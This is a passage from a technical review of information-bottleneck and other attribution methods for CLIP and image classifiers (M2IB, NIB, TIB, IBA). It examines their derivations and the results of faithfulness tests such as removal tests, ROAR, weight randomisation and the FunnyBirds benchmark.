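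## Image-text models, where no class label exists, 2023 to 2026

A mask fitted to a class can hide evidence against that class, but the class gives the method a definite output to preserve. CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, has no built-in classes. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the model's output is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Training raised the similarity between images and their own captions and lowered it between images and other images' captions.

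An image-text model's similarity score depends on the image and the text together. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) argues that Integrated Gradients, which divides an output among the features of one input, is therefore unsuitable for such models. It uses a generalisation that scores every pair of a word and an image patch. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) also scores interactions, using game theory.

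Bottleneck methods keep one input whole and look for the parts of the other that match it. When the caption "a dog is playing with a frisbee" is kept whole, the resulting map can show that an image patch matters, but not whether it matches "dog" or "frisbee".

### The caption in place of the label

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, use the caption's embedding in place of the missing label. Their method, M2IB, fits a mask inside the image encoder to maximise

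I(T;E_text) − β I(T;X_image),

where E_text is the embedding of the whole caption. A second mask, inside the text encoder, does the same with the roles reversed. The two optimisations are independent, so the words that the text mask hides still influence the image map.

The masking resembles IBA's. If R is the output of the chosen layer, then

T = *m*R + σ(1 − *m*)ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and the user chooses σ. The upper bound on I(T;X) uses a standard Gaussian as the reference distribution for every activation, whereas IBA measures each activation's usual mean and variance. This saves a step but makes the bound looser. For example, an activation that equals 3 for every image reveals nothing about any of them, but with σ = 1 and a mask of 0.5 it adds 2.1 bits to the penalty.

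For the other half of the objective, Wang and colleagues assume that the caption's embedding follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction, centred on the embedding that the image encoder produces from T. Both embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos, and the logarithm of the Gaussian density is

constant − ½(2 − 2 cos) = another constant + cos.

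Maximising the bound is therefore the same as maximising the cosine similarity, and the final loss for one pair is

−cos(E_text, embedding of T) + β KL(p(t|x), s(t)).

The derivation drops the entropy of the caption's embedding. As in VIB, this doesn't affect the optimisation, but the computed value is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on I(T;E_text).

The cosine can change by at most 2, which limits how much information the mask can let through before the penalty outweighs any possible gain. At β = 0.1, a typical setting, that limit is 20 nats for the whole image, while IBA let through roughly 39,000 on ResNet-50. The software therefore presumably averages the penalty over activations, as IBA does.

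The loss also rewards raising the similarity, whatever its original value. IBA has the same feature, which let it correct a classifier's mistakes. M2IB's map therefore shows what could make the image match the caption better, even if the model gives the pair a low similarity score.

### What M2IB found

Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, and 500 chest X-rays with radiologists' descriptions. They used a version of CLIP with a 12-layer vision transformer and, for the X-rays, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on radiology data.

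The evaluation used three removal tests. The first two keep the highlighted features, either by multiplying the image by its map or by keeping the highest-scoring half of the words. Confidence drop is the average fall in similarity, counting any rise as zero. Confidence increase is the percentage of pairs whose similarity rises. The third test, ROAR+, is a version of ROAR that fine-tunes the model on pairs without the highlighted features and measures how much worse it does on intact pairs. The table compares M2IB with the best of five other methods on each measure. Lower is better for confidence drop, and higher is better for the others.

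| Input explained | Drop: M2IB | Drop: best other | Increase: M2IB | Increase: best other | ROAR+: M2IB | ROAR+: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 1.11 | 1.12 | 41.55 | 37.41 | 10.59 | 7.66 |
| Web captions | 1.06 | 1.06 | 38.55 | 46.87 | 60.41 | 53.57 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.55 | 0.81 | 45.92 | 35.08 | 38.70 | 25.46 |
| X-ray descriptions | 2.28 | 1.16 | 35.48 | 57.20 | 16.31 | 15.79 |

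M2IB does best on images, especially X-rays. On text, Kernel SHAP and RISE raise the similarity more often. Wang and colleagues explain that a short text has few possible masks, so a method that tries many of them can find a very good one. For one image-text pair, RISE runs the model about 2,300 times and takes 7.8 seconds, while M2IB runs it 100 times and takes 1.2 seconds.

The confidence-increase test favours M2IB because the method optimises the similarity that the test measures. ROAR+ is more independent, although Wang and colleagues also used it to choose β, σ and the layer from 27 combinations. They used separate pairs for this, so they did not tune M2IB to the test data, but its score depended heavily on the choice. On web images, it ranged from 5.63 to 12.72 across the combinations, and the lowest score is below the best competing method's 7.66.

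On X-rays, M2IB's maps overlapped the boxes marking the described findings by 22.59%, slightly more than the 21.65% for an attention-based method. Wang and colleagues note that the model never learned to locate findings, so even a perfect map could score poorly. M2IB's maps also changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the model's weights.

In some photographs, M2IB highlighted only part of the sea or of a bridge. Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIP probably relies on a few patterns in these images. But a bottleneck tends to leave out redundant evidence, so M2IB's map could look the same even if CLIP used the whole bridge.

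Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared M2IB with their own gradient-based method, Grad-ECLIP. In their example photographs, Grad-ECLIP highlighted a person's hands for "holding" and legs for "standing", while M2IB failed for such verbs. Grad-ECLIP's maps are more plausible in these examples, but CLIP might recognise "holding" from the object rather than the hands. The removal tests are better evidence of which parts of an image CLIP uses. On ImageNet, where CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the class name most similar to it, Grad-ECLIP had the highest insertion score minus deletion score of all the methods compared.

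### Removing the noise and β

In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make four objections to M2IB. Its random noise can produce a different map on each run, and the map depends heavily on β. Its scores come from a KL divergence, which is never negative, so they cannot show that a feature lowers the image-text similarity. The scores also measure how much information passes through each part of the mask rather than how much each part contributes to that similarity.

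The objection about negative evidence is important because M2IB, like IBA, can at best give such evidence a score of zero. In one photograph whose subject was a dog, it highlighted a cat's face. The randomness may matter less, since the standard error of M2IB's average confidence drop on web images was only 0.01 over ten random seeds in the original experiments. Individual maps could still vary more.

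Their method, NIB, uses a single number *m* for all activations:

T = *m*R + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ².

They then let σ shrink to zero, which leaves T = *m*R, and lower *m* from 1 to 0. With sim(T) as the cosine similarity between the other input's embedding and the one computed from T, the score for position *i* is

A_i = sum over channels *c* of R_ic × ∫₀¹ [∂ sim(T)/∂T_ic] d*m*.

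NIB measures how sensitive the similarity is to each activation at every stage as the activations shrink toward zero, averages these sensitivities, and multiplies the average by the original activation. The result contains no noise and no β, and it can be negative. This is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer, with zero activations as the starting point. The calculation is valid because the other input stays fixed, but it cannot separate the interactions between words and patches.

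Zhu and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the total change:

sum of A_i = sim(R) − sim(0).

The NIB paper describes the total as the information lost when the bottleneck closes. Its theorem is stated for I(T;Y), but the paper then replaces this mutual information with cosine similarity. The equation holds for any function that changes smoothly as *m* goes from 0 to 1, because it only adds up the changes along the way. When applied to the cosine, it therefore accounts for the change in similarity rather than the loss of information. The equation also requires the exact integral, which NIB approximates with ten steps.

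The proof that lowering *m* reduces information about the input has a more serious problem. With noise, the upper bound on I(T;X) is the average of *m*²‖R‖²/(2σ²) nats, where ‖R‖² is the sum of the squared activations. This bound falls as *m* falls. But as σ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit for every *m* above zero. The difference between the bounds for two values of *m* also grows without limit, whereas in the published proof it goes to zero.

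Scaling without adding noise removes no information, so NIB keeps all of it until *m* reaches zero. CLIP's transformer layers also undo some of the shrinking, because they rescale each token before processing it. So although NIB is a reasonable attribution method, it isn't an information bottleneck in the sense of the 1999 principle.

Written as smooth formulas, the earlier two-feature models are a + b − ab for "either" and ab for "both". NIB gives each feature a score of ½ in each model. Unlike a bottleneck, it doesn't drop one of two redundant features, but its scores cannot show whether one feature is enough or both are necessary.

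### NIB's gains over M2IB

Zhu and colleagues report that, compared with state-of-the-art methods, NIB improves image interpretability by 9% and text interpretability by 58.83%, and is 63.95% faster. These figures match their results only for M2IB. The two interpretability figures each average the improvements in confidence drop and confidence increase over three datasets. For text, the confidence drop falls by an average of 82%. The confidence increase is higher by 36% of NIB's own score, which is a larger gain when measured relative to M2IB's score. The speed figure is also a share of NIB's own speed, so NIB takes about 64% less time per pair and is 2.4 to 3.1 times as fast, depending on the dataset.

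Much of the difference on images depends on M2IB's β. The main comparison uses 0.1, but Zhu and colleagues also tested other values. The table gives confidence drop, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Images: M2IB, β = 0.1 | Images: M2IB, β = 0.01 | Images: NIB | Text: M2IB, β = 0.1 | Text: M2IB, β = 0.01 | Text: NIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
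| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Flickr8k | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

With β = 0.01, M2IB does better than NIB on images in all three datasets, but NIB keeps a large lead on text. These results support the objection that M2IB is sensitive to β, but they suggest that NIB's advantage on images comes mostly from a poor choice of β for M2IB.

NIB is sensitive to the choice of layer. On ImageNet, its confidence drop for text is 0.42 at layer 9, 0.99 at layer 8 and 3.50 at layer 5. For images, the drop is lower, and therefore better, at layer 3 (0.69) than at layer 9 (0.90). A user could choose different layers for images and text, but would then be tuning NIB much as others tune β.

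NIB's text scores get worse with more steps. The text drop, where lower is better, rises from 0.21 with five steps to 0.47 with 20 on Conceptual Captions, and from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k. Zhu and colleagues describe the change on Conceptual Captions as a slight improvement, although the score got worse. More steps approximate the integral more accurately, so they should help or make little difference if NIB's success on text came from the exact theory. Even the worst of these scores is better than M2IB's, but the theory does not explain why a rougher approximation works better.

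### When the caption does not match

M2IB and NIB both assume that the image and text match. Captions from the web are often incomplete or wrong, and Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) argue in *TIB* that this damages bottleneck explanations. They cite a study of a large video collection in which more than half of the clips did not match their captions. Given a photograph of a dog with the caption "an aeroplane", M2IB still highlights the parts of the photograph that best match "aeroplane". Huang and colleagues call the result a forced explanation.

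Their analysis assumes that a dataset is a mixture. A share φ of it consists of aligned pairs, and the rest consists of several kinds of misaligned pairs. A hidden state S records which kind each pair is. With Y as the other input, the information that the objective rewards then splits into three terms:

I(T;Y) = φ I_aligned(T;Y) + (1 − φ) I_misaligned(T;Y) + I(T;Y;S).

The first two terms are the average information within aligned and misaligned pairs. The third, I(T;Y) − I(T;Y|S), arises because the state S is unknown. The equation is exact because the third term is defined as the remainder.

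Three small examples show how each term can arise. In each, half of the pairs are aligned, T shows one yes-or-no feature of the image, and Y is one yes-or-no feature of the caption.

| Example | I(T;Y) | Aligned term | Misaligned term | State term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T shows whether there is a dog. Aligned captions say so correctly and the others mention dogs at random. | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.31 |
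| T shows a watermark. It determines the wording of misaligned captions and is unrelated to aligned ones. | 0.19 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| T shows a white background. All misaligned pairs are shop photographs with white backgrounds and the caption "free delivery", and no other pair has either. | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second and third examples, the objective rewards keeping a watermark or a white background, although neither is related to what the caption describes. Huang and colleagues are concerned about these accidental dependencies.

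Their argument applies to a bottleneck trained on the whole dataset. But M2IB fits a separate mask to each pair, so a bad caption elsewhere in the dataset cannot affect the map for a good pair. Forced explanations have a simpler cause, which is that M2IB's loss rewards any increase in similarity to the given caption, even if the caption is wrong. The mixture of good and bad captions is probably more relevant to CLIP's own training, where the model could have learned to associate white backgrounds with "free delivery". In that case, a faithful map should highlight the background.

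### A variance for each pair

TIB, short for Tempered Information Bottleneck, adds a small network that predicts a variance σ² for each pair. For one pair, the loss that Huang and colleagues derive is

(*d*/2) ln σ² + ‖y − μ(T)‖²/(2σ²) + β KL(p(t|x), s(t)),

where y is the other input's embedding, μ(T) is the embedding computed from T, and *d* is the number of dimensions. A large variance reduces the weight of the second term, which measures how badly the two embeddings match. The first term stops the network from predicting a huge variance for every pair. The same σ also sets the strength of the noise in T, so an unreliable pair gets more noise wherever its mask is closed.

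The final version multiplies the first two terms by σ^(2α), with α between 0 and 1, and treats this factor as a constant when calculating gradients. This keeps high-variance pairs from losing all influence. If α = 0.5 and σ² = 4, the matching term has half its usual weight, which is equivalent to doubling β for that pair. At α = 1, the factor cancels the variance, so the matching term has the same weight for every pair.

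For a fixed mask, the variance that minimizes the loss is σ² = ‖y − μ(T)‖²/*d*. If both embeddings have length 1, this equals (2 − 2 cos)/*d*, so it depends only on the similarity that CLIP computes from the masked input. A high variance therefore reflects a low CLIP similarity and is not independent evidence that the caption is wrong. If CLIP wrongly gives a mismatched pair a high similarity, the variance should be low. Huang and colleagues write that a similarity such as the cosine can replace the squared distance. This is doubtful, because with a positive cosine the loss as written falls without limit as the variance approaches zero.

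The variance network for an image map receives only the image, yet its predictions distinguish correct captions from altered ones for the same images. This is possible only if the network's training depends on the caption, which is plausible because TIB, like M2IB, optimises a bottleneck for each image-caption pair.

### What TIB's experiments measured

Huang and colleagues tested the mixture assumption by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to CLIP's similarity scores for real image-text pairs. A mixture fitted a sample from LAION-400M, a large and noisy web collection, better than a single Gaussian did. For Conceptual Captions and Flickr8k, the best fit had only one or two components, which is weak evidence for several kinds of misalignment. Even two clear groups could just be pairs that are easy for CLIP and pairs that are hard for it.

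They then altered the captions. "Selective" captions leave out one to three details, and "perturbed" captions replace one detail with another of the same type or with a synonym. Many of these captions still describe the image correctly, if incompletely. The table shows the percentage overlap between each method's maps and the true outline of the object in RefCOCO, a collection of images with phrases that refer to particular objects.

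| Caption | Grad-ECLIP | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.48 | 14.20 | 11.96 | 16.26 |
| Selective | 11.18 | 11.76 | 9.72 | 14.21 |
| Perturbed | 8.26 | 8.73 | 7.08 | 11.83 |

TIB scores highest in every row, 2 to 3 percentage points above M2IB. But this test cannot show that TIB suppresses forced explanations, because a map scores well for finding the object even when the caption describes something else. A method that suppresses such explanations should highlight less in that case. Huang and colleagues also rescale each map's values to run from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the outline, so a faint map and a bright map with the same shape get the same score.

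The comparison on real data used random samples of 5,000 pairs from each of several collections. For images from Conceptual Captions, confidence increase was 41.21 for TIB, 38.80 for NIB and 37.20 for M2IB, and confidence drop, where lower is better, was 1.00, 1.03 and 1.11. On Flickr8k images, TIB's drop was 1.19, well below NIB's 1.49 and M2IB's 1.59. But M2IB had the lowest drop for text from Conceptual Captions, and NIB had the lowest for RefCOCO images.

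The three papers' text results on Conceptual Captions are hard to reconcile. M2IB's confidence drop is 1.06 in the original paper, 1.71 in the NIB paper and 0.90 in the TIB paper. NIB's is 0.27 in its own paper and 1.13 in the TIB paper, where it does worse than M2IB. All three papers use the same version of CLIP, but they sample different image-text pairs, and the TIB paper uses a different threshold for keeping words. NIB's large advantage on text therefore seems to depend on how the test is set up.

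Replacing TIB's predicted variance with a fixed one reduced confidence increase by 4.19 points for original captions, 3.79 for selective ones and 4.05 for perturbed ones. The loss was largest for original captions, but it should have been smallest there if the variance helped mainly by weakening the fit on mismatched pairs. The effect on confidence drop does fit that explanation, at 0.12 for original captions and 0.47 for perturbed ones. Reversing the predicted variances, so that unreliable pairs got the strongest fit, also hurt the altered captions most. The variance probably helps both by adapting the amount of compression to each pair and by reducing the influence of bad captions.

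Huang and colleagues also checked whether TIB confuses difficult captions with wrong ones. They had a language model rewrite captions more vaguely without making them false, so that "a busy bus station" became a transit hub full of travellers. With more optimisation steps, the variance fell substantially for these captions but stayed high for perturbed ones, which suggests that it can be used to tell difficult captions from wrong ones, at least after enough steps.

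### Blank maps for mismatched pairs

In Huang and colleagues' example of a completely mismatched image and caption, TIB's map is nearly blank, while other methods still highlight parts of the image. CLIP still computes a similarity score for such a pair, and something in the image and the caption determines that score. A nearly blank map seems appropriate when the caption describes an aeroplane and the photograph shows a dog, but it doesn't show what produced the score.

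The blank map is right if it is meant to show evidence that the image matches the caption and CLIP detects almost none. In that case, M2IB's bright map is misleading. But a blank map can be wrong if it is meant to show what determined the similarity. Suppose the caption is "a cat asleep", and the dog's fur raises the similarity while its face lowers it by the same amount. Both affect the output, so a map that shows neither omits the reason for the low score.

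A low similarity is also informative in itself, because CLIP learned to give mismatched pairs low scores. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in models with several types of input, describe a proof that the ideal similarity for this kind of training is the pointwise mutual information,

log [p(image, caption) / (p(image) p(caption))].

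This is zero if the image and caption occur together as often as chance would predict, and negative if less often. An explanation of a negative value has to show what makes the pair unlikely. M2IB and TIB identify only features that support the match, so they cannot explain negative values. NIB's negative scores could do so, but Zhu and colleagues did not test them separately.

TIB's blank maps could also result from high variance, which acts like a larger β. A large enough β closes the mask for any pair, even one that matches perfectly. A blank map alone does not show whether CLIP found no evidence or the penalty suppressed it. A removal test on completely mismatched pairs could help separate these explanations. If deleting parts of the dog photograph changed its similarity to "an aeroplane" as much as such deletions change a matching pair's similarity, the blank map would be hiding features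 that CLIP uses. TIB's synthetic benchmark does not settle this, because its altered captions differ from the originals in only a few details.

Explanations are probably most needed for mismatched pairs that CLIP still scores as highly similar, such as a shop photograph and the text "free delivery". A blank map would hide the mistake. TIB may avoid this because its variance follows CLIP's similarity and should be low for such a pair, but it then does little to prevent forced explanations when CLIP is wrong.

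## What tests of faithfulness have found, 2018 to 2026

A removal test could help show whether a blank map misses features that CLIP uses, but only if the test is reliable. The main doubt is that the output may fall because the damaged image is unfamiliar to the model, rather than because the deleted pixels mattered.

### Removal tests on unfamiliar inputs

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with a network whose weights they set by hand. The network counts the pixels of four colours in an image and names the most common one. To imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, they added channels that respond to any other colour and connect at random to the part that counts. The images have a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20), and the tests replaced deleted pixels with pure black, a common choice. A person would hardly notice this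 change, but it makes the network's output unpredictable.

The researchers knew which pixels the network counts, so they could rank eight attribution methods correctly and compare that ranking with the one from each removal test. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The recalculated values use the ranks in the paper's appendix, which do not reproduce the published correlations.

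| Test | Erratic network, published | Erratic network, recalculated | Second network, published | Second network, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

By either calculation, the tests agree less with the correct ranking when the network is erratic. But the correct ranking also differs between the two networks. For the erratic network, it is based on how well methods find pixels that support the winning colour, and for the second, on how well they find pixels of all four colours. The deletion test ranks the eight methods in the same order for both networks, so its lower agreement for the erratic network comes entirely from the change in the correct ranking. The insertion test's own ranking does change, with DeepSHAP last for the erratic network and first for the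 other, although both networks give the same answers on ordinary images. According to the appendix, the second network can still react to unfamiliar colours, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The replacement value has a large effect on the scores but perhaps less on the order of the methods. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tried black pixels, blur, noise and several alternatives, and reported consistent trends. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared three methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Using blur instead of zeros lowered the best method's score from 0.466 to 0.261 but did not change the order of the three methods. Large differences between methods within one paper are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, or than comparisons between papers.

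### The advantage of fitting to the test

Bottleneck methods have a built-in advantage in removal tests because they select features that preserve the output when most of the input is missing, and an insertion test measures almost the same thing.

A classifier might recognise goldfish by their bodies but also output "goldfish" for any blurred image with a sharp patch of gravel. A method that fits its mask on blurred images may select the gravel, because its objective penalises a small patch less than the whole fish. An insertion test that uses blur will then give the gravel a high score, even though the classifier ignores gravel in intact photographs. IBA is less exposed to this problem than a method that fits its mask on the test's own replacement, because IBA adds noise to a hidden layer and the tests alter pixels. Still, a good insertion score for a bottleneck method mostly confirms that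 the optimisation worked. It is evidence that the selected region is sufficient under one kind of damage, but weaker evidence of what the model uses on intact images.

The advantage doesn't guarantee a good score. For the erratic colour-counting network, IBA ranked second of the eight methods at finding pixels that support the winning colour, but seventh on insertion and sensitivity-n and eighth on deletion. The low rankings are partly due to the images, in which about half the pixels inside each coloured patch are randomly scattered background. A blurry map can find the patch but cannot rank its pixels.

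Møller and colleagues go further and train on the test itself. Their method, Ra-NEM, works as follows:

1. A masking network takes activations from the frozen model and outputs a score for every pixel.
2. The computer picks a random number *k*, anywhere from one pixel to the whole image.
3. It adds Gumbel noise to the scores, keeps the *k* highest-scoring pixels, and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise.
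4. The frozen model processes the altered image, and the loss rewards a high probability for the class it originally predicted.

Since *k* is random, the average reward is the area under the insertion curve. As in L2X, training uses a smooth approximation of the all-or-nothing choice. The loss has no β and no penalty on information.

The paper also has a recent comparison that includes IBA. There is a conflict of interest in reporting Ra-NEM's score, but not in reporting whether IBA beats the older methods. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the average over the three networks has been added to it. RISE averages the model's output over many random masks, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

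| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.490 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | 0.455 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.451 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.436 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.347 |

IBA has the second-best average, almost level with RISE. Møller and colleagues report a larger gap, 0.455 against 0.422, because RISE's published average includes a vision transformer on which it did badly. They left IBA out of the vision transformer comparison, saying they could find no work that applied it to such models, although the CoIBA paper already had.

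IBA's weaker result on ConvNeXt matters because the original IBA experiments used only ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps suit those older networks better than networks such as ConvNeXt, which divide the image into patches. This is plausible, but RISE and Grad-CAM++ also produce smooth maps, and only RISE did worse than IBA.

Ra-NEM, which does not measure information, beats IBA on two of the three networks but scores 0.127 below it on VGG-16. The two wins suggest that a bottleneck method's removal scores come mainly from preserving the output with few features, and less from the exact penalty. But Ra-NEM is trained to optimise its score, so that score is not independent evidence of faithfulness. Møller and colleagues attribute Ra-NEM's failures to predicting a map in one pass, whereas most of the other methods work directly on the image they explain.

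The deletion and insertion curves also track the probability of only one class. Elisha and colleagues point out that users often want a comparison, such as why the model chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu". Deleting fur may lower the probability of "husky" because fur is evidence for any dog. A map can therefore identify pixels that are sufficient for "husky" without showing what separates a husky from a similar dog. One of their alternative measures tracks the difference between the two classes' probabilities as the highlighted pixels are deleted.

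### Retraining changes the question

ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs by training new networks, but these can use information that the explained model ignores.

The earlier duplicated-feature example shows the consequence. X₁ is a fair bit, X₂ and the label always equal X₁, and the explained model uses only X₁. The tester replaces the highlighted features with a constant and trains a new model.

| What the map highlights | Accuracy after retraining |
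|---|---|
| X₁, the correct answer | 100% |
| X₂, which the model ignores | 100% |
| Both | 50% |

ROAR gives higher scores to maps that cause a larger fall in accuracy, so the map that highlights both features scores highest. The correct map, which highlights only the feature the model uses, scores no better than the one that highlights only the ignored feature. This result is right if the question is which features hold all the information about the label, but wrong if the question is which feature this model uses.

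Bottleneck methods are at a disadvantage here because they tend to keep only one copy of redundant evidence. This may partly explain why IBA and InputIBA did slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

The shape of the deleted area can also distort the score. If a map outlines a goldfish precisely, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a fish-shaped hole. A new network trained on such images can learn to recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly despite being precise. One remedy is to fill in the deleted pixels, as ROAD does.

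A good ROAR score is evidence that the removed features are necessary for prediction across the dataset as a whole, but it is only weak evidence about any single prediction, because the new networks learn from all the altered images together.

### What weight randomisation can rule out

Møller and colleagues also randomised each network's weights and compared the new maps with the originals on 100 photographs. A method that ignores the weights would have a rank correlation of 1. IBA's correlations were −0.07 on ResNet-50, −0.30 on ConvNeXt and −0.30 on VGG-16, so its maps depend on what the network learned.

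The negative values are still odd, because a new map unrelated to the old one would have a correlation close to zero. At −0.30, regions that were bright in the original map tend to be dim in the new one, so the image still influences the map systematically after the learned weights are gone. Averages can hide this, as with Grad-CAM++, whose correlations of 0.24, 0.00 and −0.49 on the three networks average only −0.08.

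The supplement to *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* reports a similar test of CoIBA on 1,000 photographs. The maps changed when the researchers randomised any of the tested layers, and the paper concludes that the maps are faithful. This doesn't follow, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would also produce different maps whenever the weights changed, and those maps would be pure noise.

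Trained selectors may pass the randomisation test for an equally uninformative reason. Ra-NEM's masking network takes the explained model's activations as input, so randomising the model also scrambles that input. Møller and colleagues themselves call Ra-NEM's good result unsurprising. IBA's Readout version has a similar design and would probably pass for the same reason.

### Networks with a known answer

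A more direct test uses a model whose relevant features the researcher already knows. Designing the data is not enough to establish which features a model uses. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the edge shapes, but it did no better than chance when given only the central shapes. A map that highlighted both shapes would match the design of the data but be wrong about the network.

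This is why they set the weights of the colour-counting network by hand. Its answer key assigns 1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of any other counted colour, and 0 to the background. They calculated precision, the share of a map's total score that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how strongly the map highlights those pixels. A method passes if F1, which combines the two, reaches 0.5.

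IBA passes the test for pixels of the winning colour. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation and found it the most faithful of the three. They used a smoothed ground truth because all three methods produce coarse maps. Some of these researchers had also helped develop InputIBA, but they tested the original IBA here.

When pixels of all four colours count, IBA ranks last of eight methods on the second network. The other colours affect the output by lowering the probability of the winning class, but IBA's objective does not reward highlighting them. The same method can therefore rank near the top or at the bottom, depending on whether the test counts evidence against a class as part of the explanation.

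The answer key is not a sufficient set in the bottleneck sense either. The network scores each colour by its pixel count, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Five pixels of the winning colour and none of the others would give that colour a probability of 98%. A bottleneck that compressed as far as possible could therefore drop nearly all the pixels in the answer key, and the benchmark would count it as unfaithful. IBA's high recall suggests that it compresses much less than this.

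The difference is greater in a second task, where the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10. Every white pixel contributes equally, so the answer key includes all 100, but any ten of them would produce the same output. In an insertion test adapted to this task, IBA scored 0.646, compared with 0.883 for Grad-CAM, 0.975 for Integrated Gradients and 0.500 for a random map. Zhang and colleagues attribute IBA's low score to the blur from enlarging its map and to a loss designed for classification. Another reason could be that a set of pixels sufficient to produce the output need not include every pixel that contributes.

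### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a benchmark that uses trained networks but still lets testers remove parts of an image realistically. Its images show computer-generated birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, which are labeled with every species that still fits. Deleting a wing during a test therefore produces the kind of image the model was trained on.

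For each part, the benchmark adds up the map's scores over its pixels. A part counts as highlighted if its share of the total exceeds a threshold, which the benchmark can choose to suit the method. It then calculates these measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | How much of a set of parts known to identify the species the map highlights |
| Preservation | How often the prediction stays the same when only highlighted parts remain |
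| Deletion | How often the prediction changes when the highlighted parts disappear |
| Distractibility | How well the map avoids parts and background objects that hardly affect the output |
| Single deletion | Whether the scores rank the parts by how much removing each one lowers the output |
| Target sensitivity | Whether the map moves to the right parts when the user asks about another species |

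The CoIBA supplement applies the benchmark to a vision transformer that is 97.6% accurate. The table includes IBA, CoIBA and two of the five other methods tested, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) and Generic Attention Explainability. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Measure | IBA | CoIBA | IIA | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | 96.0 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
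| Preservation | 97.8 | 94.2 | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| Deletion | 94.4 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Distractibility | 91.8 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 89.6 |
| Single deletion | 76.9 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 74.2 |
| Target sensitivity | 71.7 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

IBA scores best of the seven methods on each of the first four measures. This is fairly strong evidence, because the images are familiar to the model and researchers promoting a competing method ran the test. Preservation supports a claim that the highlighted parts are sufficient, and deletion supports a claim that they are necessary.

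But a map that highlighted the whole bird and ignored the background would also do well on these four measures. It would include every part that identifies the species, and removing those parts would change most predictions. It would also leave most of the background objects unhighlighted.

The target sensitivity test makes this explanation more likely. It picks two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should score that species' parts higher than the other map does. Random maps would get about 50%, so IBA's 71.7% is not much better than chance. IBA apparently finds the bird reliably but is less able to show which parts support a particular species. This could be because its scores depend partly on how unusual an activation is, which does not change with the species being explained.

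The single-deletion scores are modest for every method. On this scale 50% means no correlation, so IBA's 76.9% corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.54 and CoIBA's 79.0% to 0.58. Hesse and colleagues also found modest scores for all 24 combinations of models and explanation methods they examined. They note that the measure treats each part as though the model processed it separately, which may not be true.

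CoIBA has the highest overall score, at 89.8, because it does well on target sensitivity while losing only a little on the first four measures. The supplement lists IIA's overall score as 84.1, but the formula that reproduces every other row gives 88.2. With that correction, CoIBA leads the next method by 1.6 points.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer some basic questions about a model. One such question is whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

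- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a chosen baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score that it would get from its own function alone.

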